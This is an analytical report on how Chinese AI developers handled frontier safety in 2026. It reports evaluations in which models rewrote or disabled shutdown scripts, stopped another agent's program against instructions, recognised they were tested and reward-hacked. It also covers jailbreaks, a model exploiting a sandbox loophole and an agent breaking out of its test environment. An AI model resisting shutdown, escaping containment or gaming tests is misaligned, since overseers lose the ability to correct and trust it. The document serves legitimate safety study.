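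Zhipu argues more broadly that defenders need open models too. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," the company wrote on X, adding that it must also have an open shield. Huang Tiejun similarly prefers strengthening the shield to blunting the spear. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) reports that, a month before that post, Tang had argued that AI security comes from openness rather than barriers. Beijing was then considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models, so Tang was also defending the way his company reaches users abroad.

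Some evidence supports his view. The AI platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after guardrails had stopped American models from helping. Downloading a model lets defenders work without depending on a foreign company's filter, but attackers can do the same. Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people modify or use GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. Hugging Face's page for the model shows about 410,000 downloads in a month.

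The company was less cautious with a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash. It first put the model on OpenRouter and other platforms anonymously, under the name Ox Alpha, and later identified itself as the maker and released the weights. Developers release models anonymously to get honest reactions from users, but until the maker is known, nobody can look up its safety record or hold it to a pledge.

### Self-training and the call for cooperation

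On 17 September Tang announced that Zhipu had built the smallest possible loop of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. An agent running on GLM-5.3 had done most of the work of adapting GLM-5.3 Flash to Chinese-made chips. In two weeks, the amount of work the system handled in a given time roughly tripled. Tang said that full self-improvement was still far off but that the loop had started to run (吕, 2026, *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现*).

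The company had practical reasons for this work. Its service runs on more than 100,000 Chinese accelerators, and Tang complained of limited memory, immature software and documentation that engineers often had to guess at. He said that agents got stuck because they could not work out why performance had dropped, and rarely because they could not write the code. A message that throughput has fallen by 20% does not identify the faulty part, and a full test takes hours. Tang's team therefore built small, quick checks that show an agent where time is being spent and whether a calculation is right. One repair cut the time spent moving data from over 30% of running time to under 1%.

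Tang also wants to use the completed tasks to train later models. 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) describes how Zhipu plans to extend the loop. The next GLM will train in environments that the previous one built. Models will generate training data and judge much of it, with people checking samples. Agents will collect real tasks, attempt them and write the programs that mark the answers. They will also help improve the software the models run on. About 60% of the 33.5 billion yuan that Zhipu had just raised, or 20.1 billion yuan, will go towards this aim. That is roughly nine times its whole research budget in 2024.

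jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, also reports the ambition to make the next model "fully self-training". This comes close to the Beijing red line on AI that improves itself without human approval, though Zhipu does not appear to have crossed it. Tang says people still set the goals, build the feedback environments and review every high-risk change. But the plan hands some of the building to agents, and Zhipu has not explained how it decides that a change is high-risk.

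The method also has a weakness that matters for safety. Simple, objective checks work well for software, where a test can show whether a program runs faster, but no equally simple check can show whether a model has picked up an aim its makers did not intend. If a model with such an aim also wrote the tasks and marked the answers for its successor, it might pass the aim on, and people checking samples could miss it.

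Tang calls recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and also a source of new risks for human oversight, according to Li (2026) in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*. Thorbecke quotes him as saying that it will require international cooperation to guarantee safety "for not just one country, but for all the world".

He can consistently want both the technology and common rules for it, particularly if he thinks competitors will build it anyway. But cooperation between states could take years and requires nothing of Zhipu in the meantime. The company could publish its criteria for a high-risk change, or say what test result would make it stop the loop, without waiting for Washington and Beijing to agree.

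## DeepSeek: early silence on catastrophic risk and a later outside assessment

DeepSeek developed without Zhipu's close ties to the Tsinghua scientists. It published no safety evaluation until September 2025, eight months after its R1 model made it famous, and that evaluation dealt mostly with harmful requests. The bigger change came in late November 2026, when Concordia AI published an assessment of whether DeepSeek's V4 Pro model could escape human control. DeepSeek had paid for the assessment, and about a week later it issued its first written rule on catastrophic risk.

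### Ownership, money and ties to the scientists

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 and funded it from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. In a notice to users, DeepSeek describes itself as a research team exploring AGI, and for its first three years it operated like one, with a small staff of mostly young researchers. It raised large sums from outside investors only in autumn 2026. Peng, citing CNBC's sources, writes that the round might reach $15 billion. By 19 November, 31 investors were publicly known and Liang still had control, according to a Yicai headline.

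Pressure from outside shareholders plausibly explains Zhipu's caution about safety spending, but it can't explain DeepSeek's early silence. Liang could have put a tenth of DeepSeek's budget into safety research without persuading investors.

DeepSeek had few links to the scientists. None of the business leaders who signed the Beijing red lines in 2024 came from the company. It signed the Chinese industry pledge that December but did not join the other companies that renewed it in 2025. One early link was through China's safety standard for generative AI. CSET's translation of the standard lists a DeepSeek company among the drafters, alongside Fudan, Peking and Zhejiang universities and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center, which is closely tied to Shanghai AI Laboratory. The standard is largely about content security, so the drafters may not have discussed pathogens or loss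 of control.

### R1 and the *Nature* paper

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Its first published safety evaluation appeared that September in a *Nature* paper on R1, according to Longterm Wiki's *DeepSeek Warns of Jailbreak Risks in Open-Source AI Models*.

DeepSeek's researchers tested R1 with public and in-house sets of harmful requests, in many languages, and with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). They rated R1 on its own as moderately safe, about as safe as a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and safer with the filters DeepSeek runs on its own service. Open models, including R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, were particularly vulnerable to jailbreaks. The researchers warned that a jailbroken R1 could produce a workable plan for making explosives, and that anyone could retrain a public model to weaken its protections.

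This was fairly candid, but it covered little of what the scientists were worried about. The tests mainly measured whether R1 refuses harmful requests. They did not show how much R1 would help someone who got past the refusals, or whether it could copy itself to another machine. By then, people had been downloading the model for eight months.

DeepSeek was willing to publish awkward facts in a scientific paper. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the paper's supplement, where the researchers acknowledge that some web pages in the data behind R1's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of copying from it.

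Digitimes reported in September 2025, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had tested for frontier risks and kept the results private. According to Digitimes, Chinese companies avoid publicising risks because regulators and investors are reluctant to accept a model that looks dangerous. For DeepSeek, only the regulators would have been a serious concern at that time. If the report is right, the company was worried enough to test for catastrophic risk more than a year before it published a rule. Readers who wanted to know whether DeepSeek's models could replicate themselves had to rely on Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had tested two of them that summer.

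### The V4 models

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 and a revised version in August. Its technical report compared V4 with leading American models on several benchmarks. CAISI found that V4 did worse on some tests that DeepSeek had not featured, including a test of hacking skill. V4 was somewhat less dangerous, on that evidence, than DeepSeek's own figures might suggest.

Outsiders continued to do most of the published safety testing. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that FAR.AI, an American research group, found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle across high-risk areas. In October, Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua, ran 34 evaluations of agents powered by a smaller model, V4.1 Flash. The group took no money, computing power or special access from DeepSeek, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety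 gaps in independent tests* (2026).

### Could V4 Pro escape human control?

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) was the first of these evaluations that DeepSeek initiated. DeepSeek commissioned it and agreed in advance to a fee that did not depend on the results. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek had no right to review, change or block the findings. Anyone can download the full report from Concordia AI's website.

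The testers compared the August version of V4 Pro with the April version, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran the model with and without additional guardrails, using both standard benchmarks and deliberate attacks. They also checked whether its training data included benchmark questions, and searched the logs for signs that it had detected that it was being tested, refused a task meant to measure its ability, or found an unintended shortcut.

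| Risk area | Result for the August version of V4 Pro |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Helps users find and exploit security flaws; cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | Beats human baselines on some benchmarks; may help with laboratory troubleshooting and with interpreting DNA and protein sequences |
| Chemistry | Knows a great deal, but was not the strongest model tested |
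| Harmful manipulation | Makes covert attempts that are easier to spot than the April version's; avoids persuasion on harmful topics much more often than before, but less than other models |
| Loss of control | Has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long; rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them |

V4 Pro probably could not escape human control, mainly because it is not capable enough, but it does not reliably allow itself to be shut down. This is concerning because developers are working to make the next models more capable, and this behavior will persist unless they train it out.

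Fangcun AI found similar behaviour in V4.1 Flash. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when its instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown. In another test, it stopped a different agent's program to free up memory despite an instruction not to interfere. The researchers wrote that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution". The drop to 2% fits that explanation better than it fits a wish to survive. It also means that an operator can prevent most of the problem by adding one sentence to the instructions. But people who download a model may not know to add it, and 2% is still a lot for an agent that performs thousands of jobs.

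Neither shutdown figure is an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use. Both groups saw the models recognise that they were being tested. That might make a model behave better than usual, or it might lead the model to treat the scenario as a puzzle and do something it otherwise would not.

Concordia AI is most worried about deliberate attacks. Jailbreaks that adapted to V4 Pro's responses cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With guardrails on, it was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models, but downloaded copies come without the guardrails.

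The assessment probably understates the danger from downloaded copies. Concordia AI tested the model through an online connection, so the assessment did not include deliberately retraining the model for harm, a test that Concordia's guidance with Zhipu recommends.

Concordia AI also earns money by advising companies, which gives it some reason to please them. But a client is unlikely to have chosen the 40% figure as the headline, and other researchers can check the work because the method is published.

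### Gaming the test

The logs also contained signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. V4 Pro sometimes searched for the answer directly or exploited weaknesses in the test environment. Concordia AI found few exact shortcuts but thought the tendency needed watching.

DeepSeek's researchers knew from training R1 that when another model marks the answers, the model in training can learn to exploit the marker. They explain in the *Nature* paper that they preferred fixed rules where possible, such as checking whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program runs. They treated this exploitation mainly as an obstacle to good training. It is also a safety problem, because a model rewarded for appearing to succeed may learn to make failed work look successful when a person checks it.

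Liang co-authored a later DeepSeek paper on agents, which describes their behaviour as potentially "untrustworthy", according to Thorbecke (2026). Thorbecke described the paper as recent in the column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, dated 6 October 2026.

### What Liang Wenfeng and Liu Shengyu said

That paper seems to be the closest Liang has come to a public warning. An unreliable agent could be dangerous, but the word "untrustworthy" in a technical paper with several authors is much weaker than Andrew Yao's warnings about deception and existential risk. Liang controls DeepSeek and presumably approved its December policy too, but a company document does not show what he personally fears.

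One of his researchers has been much more open. On 13 September 2026 Liu Shengyu, who writes the low-level programs that make models run fast on chips, published an essay on his personal blog. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of it. Liu expected AI to match or surpass his work within six months to a year, and thought he would then have to direct AI agents to keep his job.

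He kept working on it because he thought stopping would achieve nothing. If he slacked off or sabotaged a training run, other companies' models would advance anyway and end his career in the same way. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote. His more hopeful reason was that he thought DeepSeek's cheap, open models might make a future he feared a little less likely, one in which a few companies control the best AI and everyone else makes do with feeble versions.

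Liu is probably right that one engineer's resignation would not slow the industry much, but the argument is far weaker for DeepSeek as a whole. R1 showed how much one company can change the pace of the others, and anyone who downloads DeepSeek's weights can build on its progress. To engineers at Moonshot or OpenAI, DeepSeek is one of the rivals that would continue even if they quit. If every company reasons this way, each helps create the race it considers inevitable.

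Even if Liu has to stay in the race, DeepSeek could still test its models before releasing them. He considers only continuing the work or giving up, but a company can also keep developing models and delay the release of a dangerous one. He compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. This comparison weakens his case for openness, because if AI is anything like an atomic bomb, giving it to everyone is hard to justify.

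The essay is evidence of little more than how one well-informed employee thinks. Liu worried mainly about his craft and who holds power, not about mass death. The post had more than 100,000 views in two days, and on 15 September he added that it was only his personal view, according to the Korean outlet iNews24. DeepSeek neither endorsed the essay nor asked him to take it down.

### DeepSeek on the four tests

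DeepSeek has announced an ethics committee but no full-time team for catastrophic risk. Yicai Global reports that the committee has a chair and two vice-chairs and can invite outside experts when necessary. The policy requires a model's evaluators to be independent of the people who manage its release, which suggests that DeepSeek has evaluators or plans to appoint some.

DeepSeek has had a written rule since 3 December 2026. According to ChinaTechNews, the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. It promises to state in each future model card which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish the model, but it does not promise to publish its full analyses of the most capable models.

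The rule would not have restricted V4 Pro much. Concordia AI found that the August version's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight models in all five areas, which would probably put it in DeepSeek's lowest tier, L1. DeepSeek could then release the weights after an ordinary safety assessment, without the committee's approval, even though the model rewrites shutdown scripts. The tiers are based on a model's abilities, so they do not account for this behaviour. DeepSeek's policy does distinguish a model that can deceive from one that also tends to, and its evaluations cover both abilities and tendencies, as 凤凰网 notes. The ordinary assessment could therefore still catch the problem if the company decides that 40% is too high.

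The Concordia AI assessment meets the standard for published tests because DeepSeek commissioned it and it names both the model and the dangers it covers, but the *Nature* paper mostly does not meet that standard.

There is no clear example yet of DeepSeek changing a decision for safety reasons. The assessment of the August version came out in late November, too late to affect its release. The August version was much safer than the April one, so DeepSeek must have changed something in between, but it has not said that it gave up time or performance to do so. Under the policy, the company can now pause a release, switch to another version of the model or remove a dangerous ability, but it has not yet had to do any of these in public.

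### Why DeepSeek changed

DeepSeek gives only a general reason in the policy, which the Chinese business outlet 每经网 quotes. The company says a growing number of studies suggest that frontier models may already be able to cause systemic harm, but it names no scientist, incident or regulator. It did not respond when the *South China Morning Post* asked about the assessment.

Events in autumn 2026 can explain why DeepSeek began to publish, but its concern with safety came earlier. It had already made V4 Pro safer by August, before the government's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 in September and the reports of DeepSeek's funding round in October. If Digitimes's sources were right, DeepSeek was privately testing for frontier risks a year before the V4 Pro improvements.

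The scientists most clearly influenced the content of the assessment. DeepSeek drew on the Shanghai framework's red lines and chose Concordia AI, one of the framework's two publishers, to test its model. This is stronger evidence of influence than exists for any statement by Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin or Xue Lan.

Incidents may also have helped prompt the policy. In July an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, which illustrated the danger for any company that builds agents. The shutdown results are a less likely cause, even though Concordia AI published them only about a week before the policy. DeepSeek had commissioned the assessment much earlier, and writing a 12-page policy summary and setting up a new committee presumably took longer than a week.

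Chinese officials were sending mixed signals. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September the minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime. According to Thorbecke, by the end of November officials had also announced plans for a law covering AI's whole life cycle. A company that expected such a law would have good reason to write its own rules first.

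European law may also have influenced the policy. DeepSeek calls its subject "systemic risk", the term that the EU's AI Act uses for dangers from the most capable general-purpose models. The Shanghai framework uses the term more narrowly, so DeepSeek's choice is some evidence of European influence. DeepSeek's four areas also closely match those in the EU's code of practice for such models, but this alone proves little because the Shanghai framework's red lines cover much the same areas. The European AI Office also selected Concordia AI as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on requirements for outside evaluators. DeepSeek may have wanted documents that would satisfy foreign regulators and the customers they regulate.

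The investors' influence is the hardest to judge. They may have asked for a safety policy before they invested, and the policy followed within weeks of the reports that named them. However, none of the deal's public terms concern safety, and Liang kept control of the company, so the investors could probably have asked for a policy but not forced him to adopt one.

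## ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot: safety steps taken in autumn 2026

Three other large developers acted before DeepSeek published its policy. In October 2026 ByteDance announced a frontier safety research team, and Moonshot released a model after removing cyberattack material from its training. Tencent took a similar step with its Hy4 model in November and then published a long system card. Chinese companies therefore do sometimes act on concern about catastrophic risk. But each company did only part of what the four tests require, and little evidence connects their steps with the scientists.

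| Company | Staff | Written rule | Published tests | Changed decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | New team, hiring ten researchers | None known | None known | None known |
| Moonshot | None known | None known | Hacking scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro | Left cyberattack material out of training |
| Tencent | In-house testers, number unknown | None known | 81-page system card for Hy4 | Left hacking material out of training |

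### ByteDance's Alignment and Preparedness team

On 14 October ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, advertised for ten researchers to join a new Alignment and Preparedness team. Alignment means making a model act in line with human goals and safety requirements, and preparedness means getting ready for dangers that more capable models may bring. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) notes that major Chinese developers rarely disclose such efforts. The state-backed newspaper The Paper had reported a day earlier that Seed was the first Chinese frontier laboratory to set up a standalone department for safety and alignment.

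The department's remit covers much of what the scientists mean by safety. Its researchers will work on safety training at each stage of a model's development, automated searches for vulnerabilities, tools that monitor and explain a model's behaviour, and simulated environments for testing agents. Tech Times UK's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Launches Global Hiring Drive for AI Safety Experts* (2026) reports, citing The Paper, that the department will also address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This work is very different from screening a chatbot's political answers, so ByteDance's plans, at least, pass the staffing test.

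The team is part of the unit that trains the models, so it should be able to influence a model before it is finished. But its members presumably answer to managers who also want to release models quickly, and neither AsiaOne nor Tech Times UK reports that the team can delay a release.

ByteDance already had a department with "safety" in its name, which TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) described in August as a top-level unit, equal in rank to Seed. Its head, Wang Yinglei, had overseen platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. The department grew out of a data team from 2023, and most of its reported work is finding, generating and cleaning training data and judging its quality, so its existence is weak evidence that ByteDance is concerned about catastrophic risk. The Alignment and Preparedness team ranks lower in the company, but its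 work is much more relevant to that risk.

Ten people is few for a company of ByteDance's size. The announcement, as AsiaOne reports it, gives no figure for Seed's total research staff. Ten people would satisfy Lee Kai-Fu's one-fifth proposal only in a unit of fifty or fewer. Even at Zhipu, a much smaller company, they would have been only 1.5% of the research and development staff in mid-2025. ByteDance's team may include people who moved from elsewhere in the company, so it could be larger than ten.

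Seed promises the team computing power and research resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams, but "comparable" could mean per researcher or in total. For a team of about ten, matching the amount per researcher would be a modest expense, while matching the total would be an extraordinary one.

Seed gave a commercial reason for the investment, saying that safety and alignment will determine whether companies can deploy models at scale. A safety team with a business purpose is more likely to survive a budget cut than one that depends on a founder's conscience. But the argument works best for dangers that customers notice, such as an agent that deletes their files. A model that helps a stranger design a pathogen may cause paying customers no trouble until it is too late, so this reason alone would not justify much work on preventing biological weapons.

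The team will also seek independent testing and work with universities and research institutions. ByteDance could meet the standard for published results if it names the models and releases the findings. So far it has announced staff and a research programme but has not shown that their work can change a product. Some of the jobs are in San Jose, California, where ByteDance can recruit from American laboratories with more experience of this work.

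### Moonshot's Kimi K3 and its sandbox incident

Moonshot was under heavy foreign scrutiny before it changed its training. In July 2026 it announced Kimi K3 and promised to release the model's weights openly. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) judged that the model could compete with the latest models from leading American laboratories. A joint American and British evaluation rated it lower, as roughly equal to American frontier models from about six months earlier, according to Lawfare.

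In response, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of "large scale distillation", which means training a model on the answers of a competitor's model. Lawfare also reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible.

Frontier Security, an American company, then found that K3 exploited a loophole in its sandbox during cybersecurity testing. A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment where testers can watch a model try dangerous things without harming real systems. Thorbecke, who described the incident in October, treats it as a sign that Chinese models can escape containment too.

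The incident is fairly weak evidence of loss of control. Her column gives no sign that K3 reached outside systems, whereas the OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face. A model told to hack may also treat a flaw in its sandbox as part of the exercise, much as DeepSeek's V4 Pro sometimes looked for shortcuts in its tests. But testers rely on sandboxes to keep a model's mistakes harmless, so it hardly matters to them whether the model meant to get out. An unreliable sandbox makes it riskier to test the next model, which will probably be better at hacking.

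### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. The company had removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Its predecessor had scored 33%.

The cut doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it was small relative to K3.1 Pro's improvement over its predecessor. The model gained 48 percentage points instead of 57.5, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. The released model was still far better at hacking than the one that had worried Washington in July.

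The score probably remained high because hacking depends so closely on ordinary programming. A model that can read a large program and find the mistake in it has already learned much of what an attacker needs, even if it has never seen an account of an attack. Removing such accounts may therefore achieve less as models become better programmers. It may work better in biology, where a model needs specific facts about organisms and procedures and cannot work them all out by reasoning.

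Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, twelve days after the release. Unlike a filter on the company's servers, the reduction also applies to downloaded copies. Someone with enough computing power could retrain a copy on attack material, but would have to find the material and pay for the training.

An attacker can also choose another model, such as Zhipu's GLM-5.3, so a cut by one company does little to reduce the total danger unless other developers of strong open models make similar cuts. This is a good argument for common rules, but Moonshot's step still had some value, because somebody has to go first and the company showed that the drawbacks were tolerable.

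Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. He calculated that it was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Moonshot had reduced a dangerous ability and still ranked first among its open-weight competitors. This weakens companies' argument that competition is a reason to avoid such measures, at least where the dangerous ability is a small part of what customers want.

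Moonshot meets the criterion of a changed decision, since it gave a safety reason and accepted a measurable loss. The hacking scores count as a published test of a named danger in a named model. They do not cover biological weapons or whether K3.1 Pro would resist shutdown, a natural question after the sandbox incident. Moonshot also is not known to have said what score would have been too high for release. Without such a limit, the company can make the same kind of cut next time and still publish a model that scores 95%.

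### What Tencent left out of Hy4

When Tencent launched Hy4 on 4 November, it said that it had limited the cybersecurity material in the model's training to defensive content. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) lists three subjects that the company filtered out:

- exploit development, or writing programs that take advantage of a flaw;
- reverse engineering, or working out how a finished program functions;
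- penetration testing, or breaking into a system to find its weaknesses, usually with the owner's permission.

Security firms do all three for legitimate reasons, so Tencent made Hy4 less useful to some customers who would have paid for it. The company still trained the model to find flaws and help repair them, according to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of Reuters' reporting. Finding a flaw is also the first step in an attack, but Tencent's filter covers building attacks, the skill that had improved faster in Zhipu's models.

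Tencent said the filtering had removed Hy4's hacking abilities, according to BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026). That is a strong claim, since the same method left K3.1 Pro with a score of 81%. Tencent may have filtered more thoroughly, or Hy4 may have been worse at hacking to begin with. Reuters gives no scores from before and after the filtering that would settle the matter.

Tencent's steps on biology are less clear. Chang (2026) writes in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* that the company limited cybersecurity data to reduce misuse in both cyberattacks and harmful biological research. But removing hacking manuals would hardly affect a model's knowledge of viruses. For biology, Tencent mainly cites test results. It says Hy4 remains far below high-risk thresholds because the model cannot turn basic biological knowledge into protocols that someone could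 carry out.

This may well be true of Hy4, but the safeguard is fragile. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, has outlined plans for an "autonomous science lab" that would run complex experiments from start to finish. An AI system in such a lab would need to turn knowledge into workable protocols. Tencent is therefore trying to develop an ability very close to the one Hy4 lacks, and if it succeeds, it will need a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model lacking it.

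Yao seems aware of the general problem. He expects AI to become good enough at hacking and biology to do real harm, and thinks biology may be the harder of the two to manage. He told a science symposium that Chinese companies and open-source developers everywhere must take these risks seriously.

### The system card and its outside evaluations

Tencent published Hy4's weights on 20 November, along with the 81-page system card, which TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) calls a safety evaluation card. Some of the results had appeared at launch. According to InternetUA, Tencent's security specialists found no sign of an increased risk that people would use Hy4 to break into programs or bypass their protections. They also found that the model could not make harmful biological experiments substantially easier.

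The outside evaluations matter more, because Tencent had an obvious interest in a good result. Thorbecke doesn't name the evaluators or report their findings. Their access to the model, their payment and their right to publish would all affect how far their approval can be trusted. DeepSeek and Concordia AI disclosed these terms for their assessment later that month.

The details on biology matter because in 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory could not rule out that most of the models it tested had crossed its early-warning "yellow line" in that area. Hy4 is newer and ranked second among Chinese models in a tally by Artificial Analysis, so a result "far below" the danger level is somewhat surprising. Tencent may have used a much higher threshold than the laboratory's yellow line, or its tests may not have brought out everything the model could do.

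The full card's timing was better than usual for the weights but not for the online service. TechNode's *Tencent launches Hy4 with vision and computer-use capabilities* (2026) reports that people could use the model on 4 November through Tencent's products and other companies' platforms. That was 16 days before the full card appeared, though Tencent could still have restricted the online service in that time.

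Tencent's licence allows anyone to modify Hy4 and use it commercially, and the company supplies resources for further training. These help a hospital or software firm adapt the model, but could also help someone restore the skills that Tencent left out. The model's size offers some protection, since 770 billion parameters require far more hardware than a hobbyist owns, but it would not stop a government or a well-funded criminal group.

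Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship that autumn and kept the more powerful version closed. It didn't state a safety reason, so this is weaker evidence of concern than the cuts at Moonshot and Tencent.

### Self-improvement at Tencent

Tencent's public safety statements about Hy4 focus on hacking and biology. The company says much less about loss of control, although it is giving its models a growing role in their own development.

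An earlier version of Hy4, called Hy4 preview, helped to improve its own training methods, data strategies, evaluation frameworks and low-level software. Tencent says the model proposed approaches, ran experiments and used the results in later rounds, and calls this an early-stage loop of recursive self-improvement. The preview also found bottlenecks in the system that runs it and increased the amount of work that system could handle by 31.8%. According to Tencent's launch announcement, the finished Hy4 then used a set of software tools called Hyra 2.0 to improve the training infrastructure for smaller models of the same design.

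Faster software is fairly harmless, and nothing in the announcement suggests that the models acted without approval, which the Beijing red lines forbid. Work on evaluation frameworks deserves more care, because a model that helps design the tests for its successors could weaken them without anyone noticing. Zhipu's plan for self-training has a similar weakness.

Tencent presented these loops as technical achievements. The company may have internal limits on them, but it is not known to have published a rule on which changes need human approval or what result would make it stop.

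### Three announcements in three weeks

ByteDance, Moonshot and Tencent announced their steps on 14 October, 23 October and 4 November respectively. Tencent is unlikely to have filtered its data and finished training a very large model in the twelve days after Moonshot's release, although a company can make some changes late in training. The companies' plans probably overlapped, which suggests that their causes go back at least to the summer. This is an inference from timing, and each company may have had its own reasons.

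Several incidents could have contributed to these steps, including the Hugging Face break-in in July. Reuters connects Hy4's release to a series of AI-driven cyberattacks around the world. Tech Times UK found no established incident at ByteDance that would explain its new team.

In October, AI agents linked to Tencent Cloud behaved unexpectedly while browsing the web and searched for information on Amap, Alibaba's mapping service. Tencent was using the agents to test other developers' models. It said that its own Hunyuan models were not responsible and that an internal review had found no deliberate targeting or coordination. It promised tighter control of agents' internet access and closer monitoring of their activity. InternetUA mentions the incident as background to Hy4, but it probably came too late to cause the filtering. It also concerns a different problem, because a model with no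 hacking skill can still browse the web in unexpected ways.

Moonshot's sandbox incident is more closely related to its later decision, since both involve hacking. But the company cited misuse, meaning people using the model for attacks, whereas in the sandbox the model itself exceeded its limits. Moonshot is not known to have publicly connected the two.

Foreign pressure is a plausible cause for Moonshot in particular, because a company facing possible sanctions has good reason to look responsible. But the American accusation was about copying, and a lower hacking score doesn't address that. It does address another American worry, which Lawfare describes, that everyone on the planet could soon have access to powerful AI hacking tools.

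Chinese officials had similar worries. On 7 July Reuters reported that they had met AI companies to discuss export restrictions or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones, according to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). Trivium China says the reported talks included Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, and that the government is trying to balance competitiveness, security risk and controllability. A developer that reaches foreign users by publishing weights would want to show officials that doing so was safe. The new safety framework in September and plans for an AI law gave companies further reason to prepare.

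Xi Jinping also spoke publicly in July about loss of control over AI, apparently for the first time. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* doubts that this shows concern about alignment as specialists abroad understand it, but companies would have had reason to respond to the speech either way. ByteDance's choice of alignment as the name and subject of its team is equally consistent with the new official interest and with the company's plans to sell agents.

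Moonshot and Tencent both chose to limit hacking. Hacking is only one of the scientists' five red lines, but it was the danger that had already caused visible damage and led governments to restrict models. If the scientists' warnings had been the main motive, the two companies would probably have paid more attention to loss of control, which Andrew Yao and his colleagues had stressed for years. The scientists' influence is more plausible at ByteDance, whose remit is much closer to their agenda.

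That influence could have come by more than one route. Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, but the team appeared two years and seven months later, which is a long delay if the one led directly to the other. Moonshot and Tencent filtered hacking material out of their training data, the method that the London statement recommends for dangerous biology. They may have taken the idea from the statement, but developers elsewhere had been discussing it for some time.

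Concordia AI covered ByteDance's department in its newsletter on 15 October and Moonshot's cuts on 29 October. Both items appeared after the companies had acted, so they aren't evidence that Concordia advised either company. Concordia has a much firmer connection to DeepSeek, which hired it.

Tencent may have learned some of its practice from abroad through hires such as Yao Shunyu, who came from OpenAI. OpenAI was publishing system cards long before Tencent did. Tencent, Huawei and Alibaba also helped draft a frontier safety report for the World Internet Conference in early November. The drafters warned that better pathogen design could create major risks to public health. The report came out at about the same time as Hy4, so it is better evidence of what the companies were willing to sign than of why Tencent acted.

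## Do companies leave safety rules to the state?

No known rule required ByteDance to hire a frontier safety team, Moonshot and Tencent to leave hacking material out of training, or DeepSeek to publish conditions for releasing its models. One explanation for why Chinese companies had done so little before these steps is that they leave safety to the government and do what it checks. This explains their approach to content security well, and much of their delay on catastrophic risk, but it explains the recent steps only if the companies were preparing for rules they expected.

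### The argument

One view is that scientists advise the state, the state decides what safety means, and companies do the safety work that officials check. Until recently officials checked content security, so companies assigned their safety staff to it. On this view, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin could get an executive to sign a statement about catastrophic risk, but they could not give the company a reason to pay for tests whose results no official would read.

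An executive can take the danger seriously and still think the state should set the safety rules, just as builders can care about preventing fires and still follow the fire code rather than write their own, as most do.

Few people outside the government can ask companies to do more. The American podcaster Nathan Labenz, who spent two weeks in China in July 2026, argues in Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* that the country has no equivalent of America's AI safety nonprofits, where a few people with an unpopular idea can persuade one rich donor to support them for years. In China, people with institutional careers do similar work at universities. Concordia AI is a partial exception, but it also sells advice to companies.

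If companies leave safety to the state, we would expect them to do well on whatever officials check and to do little about catastrophic risk until a rule requires it.

### How a chatbot gets approved

Officials do most of their checking through filing, in which the Cyberspace Administration reviews public AI services before launch. In *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk based on Concordia AI's research, Ng describes the company's part of the process. Labenz describes the official reviews that follow.

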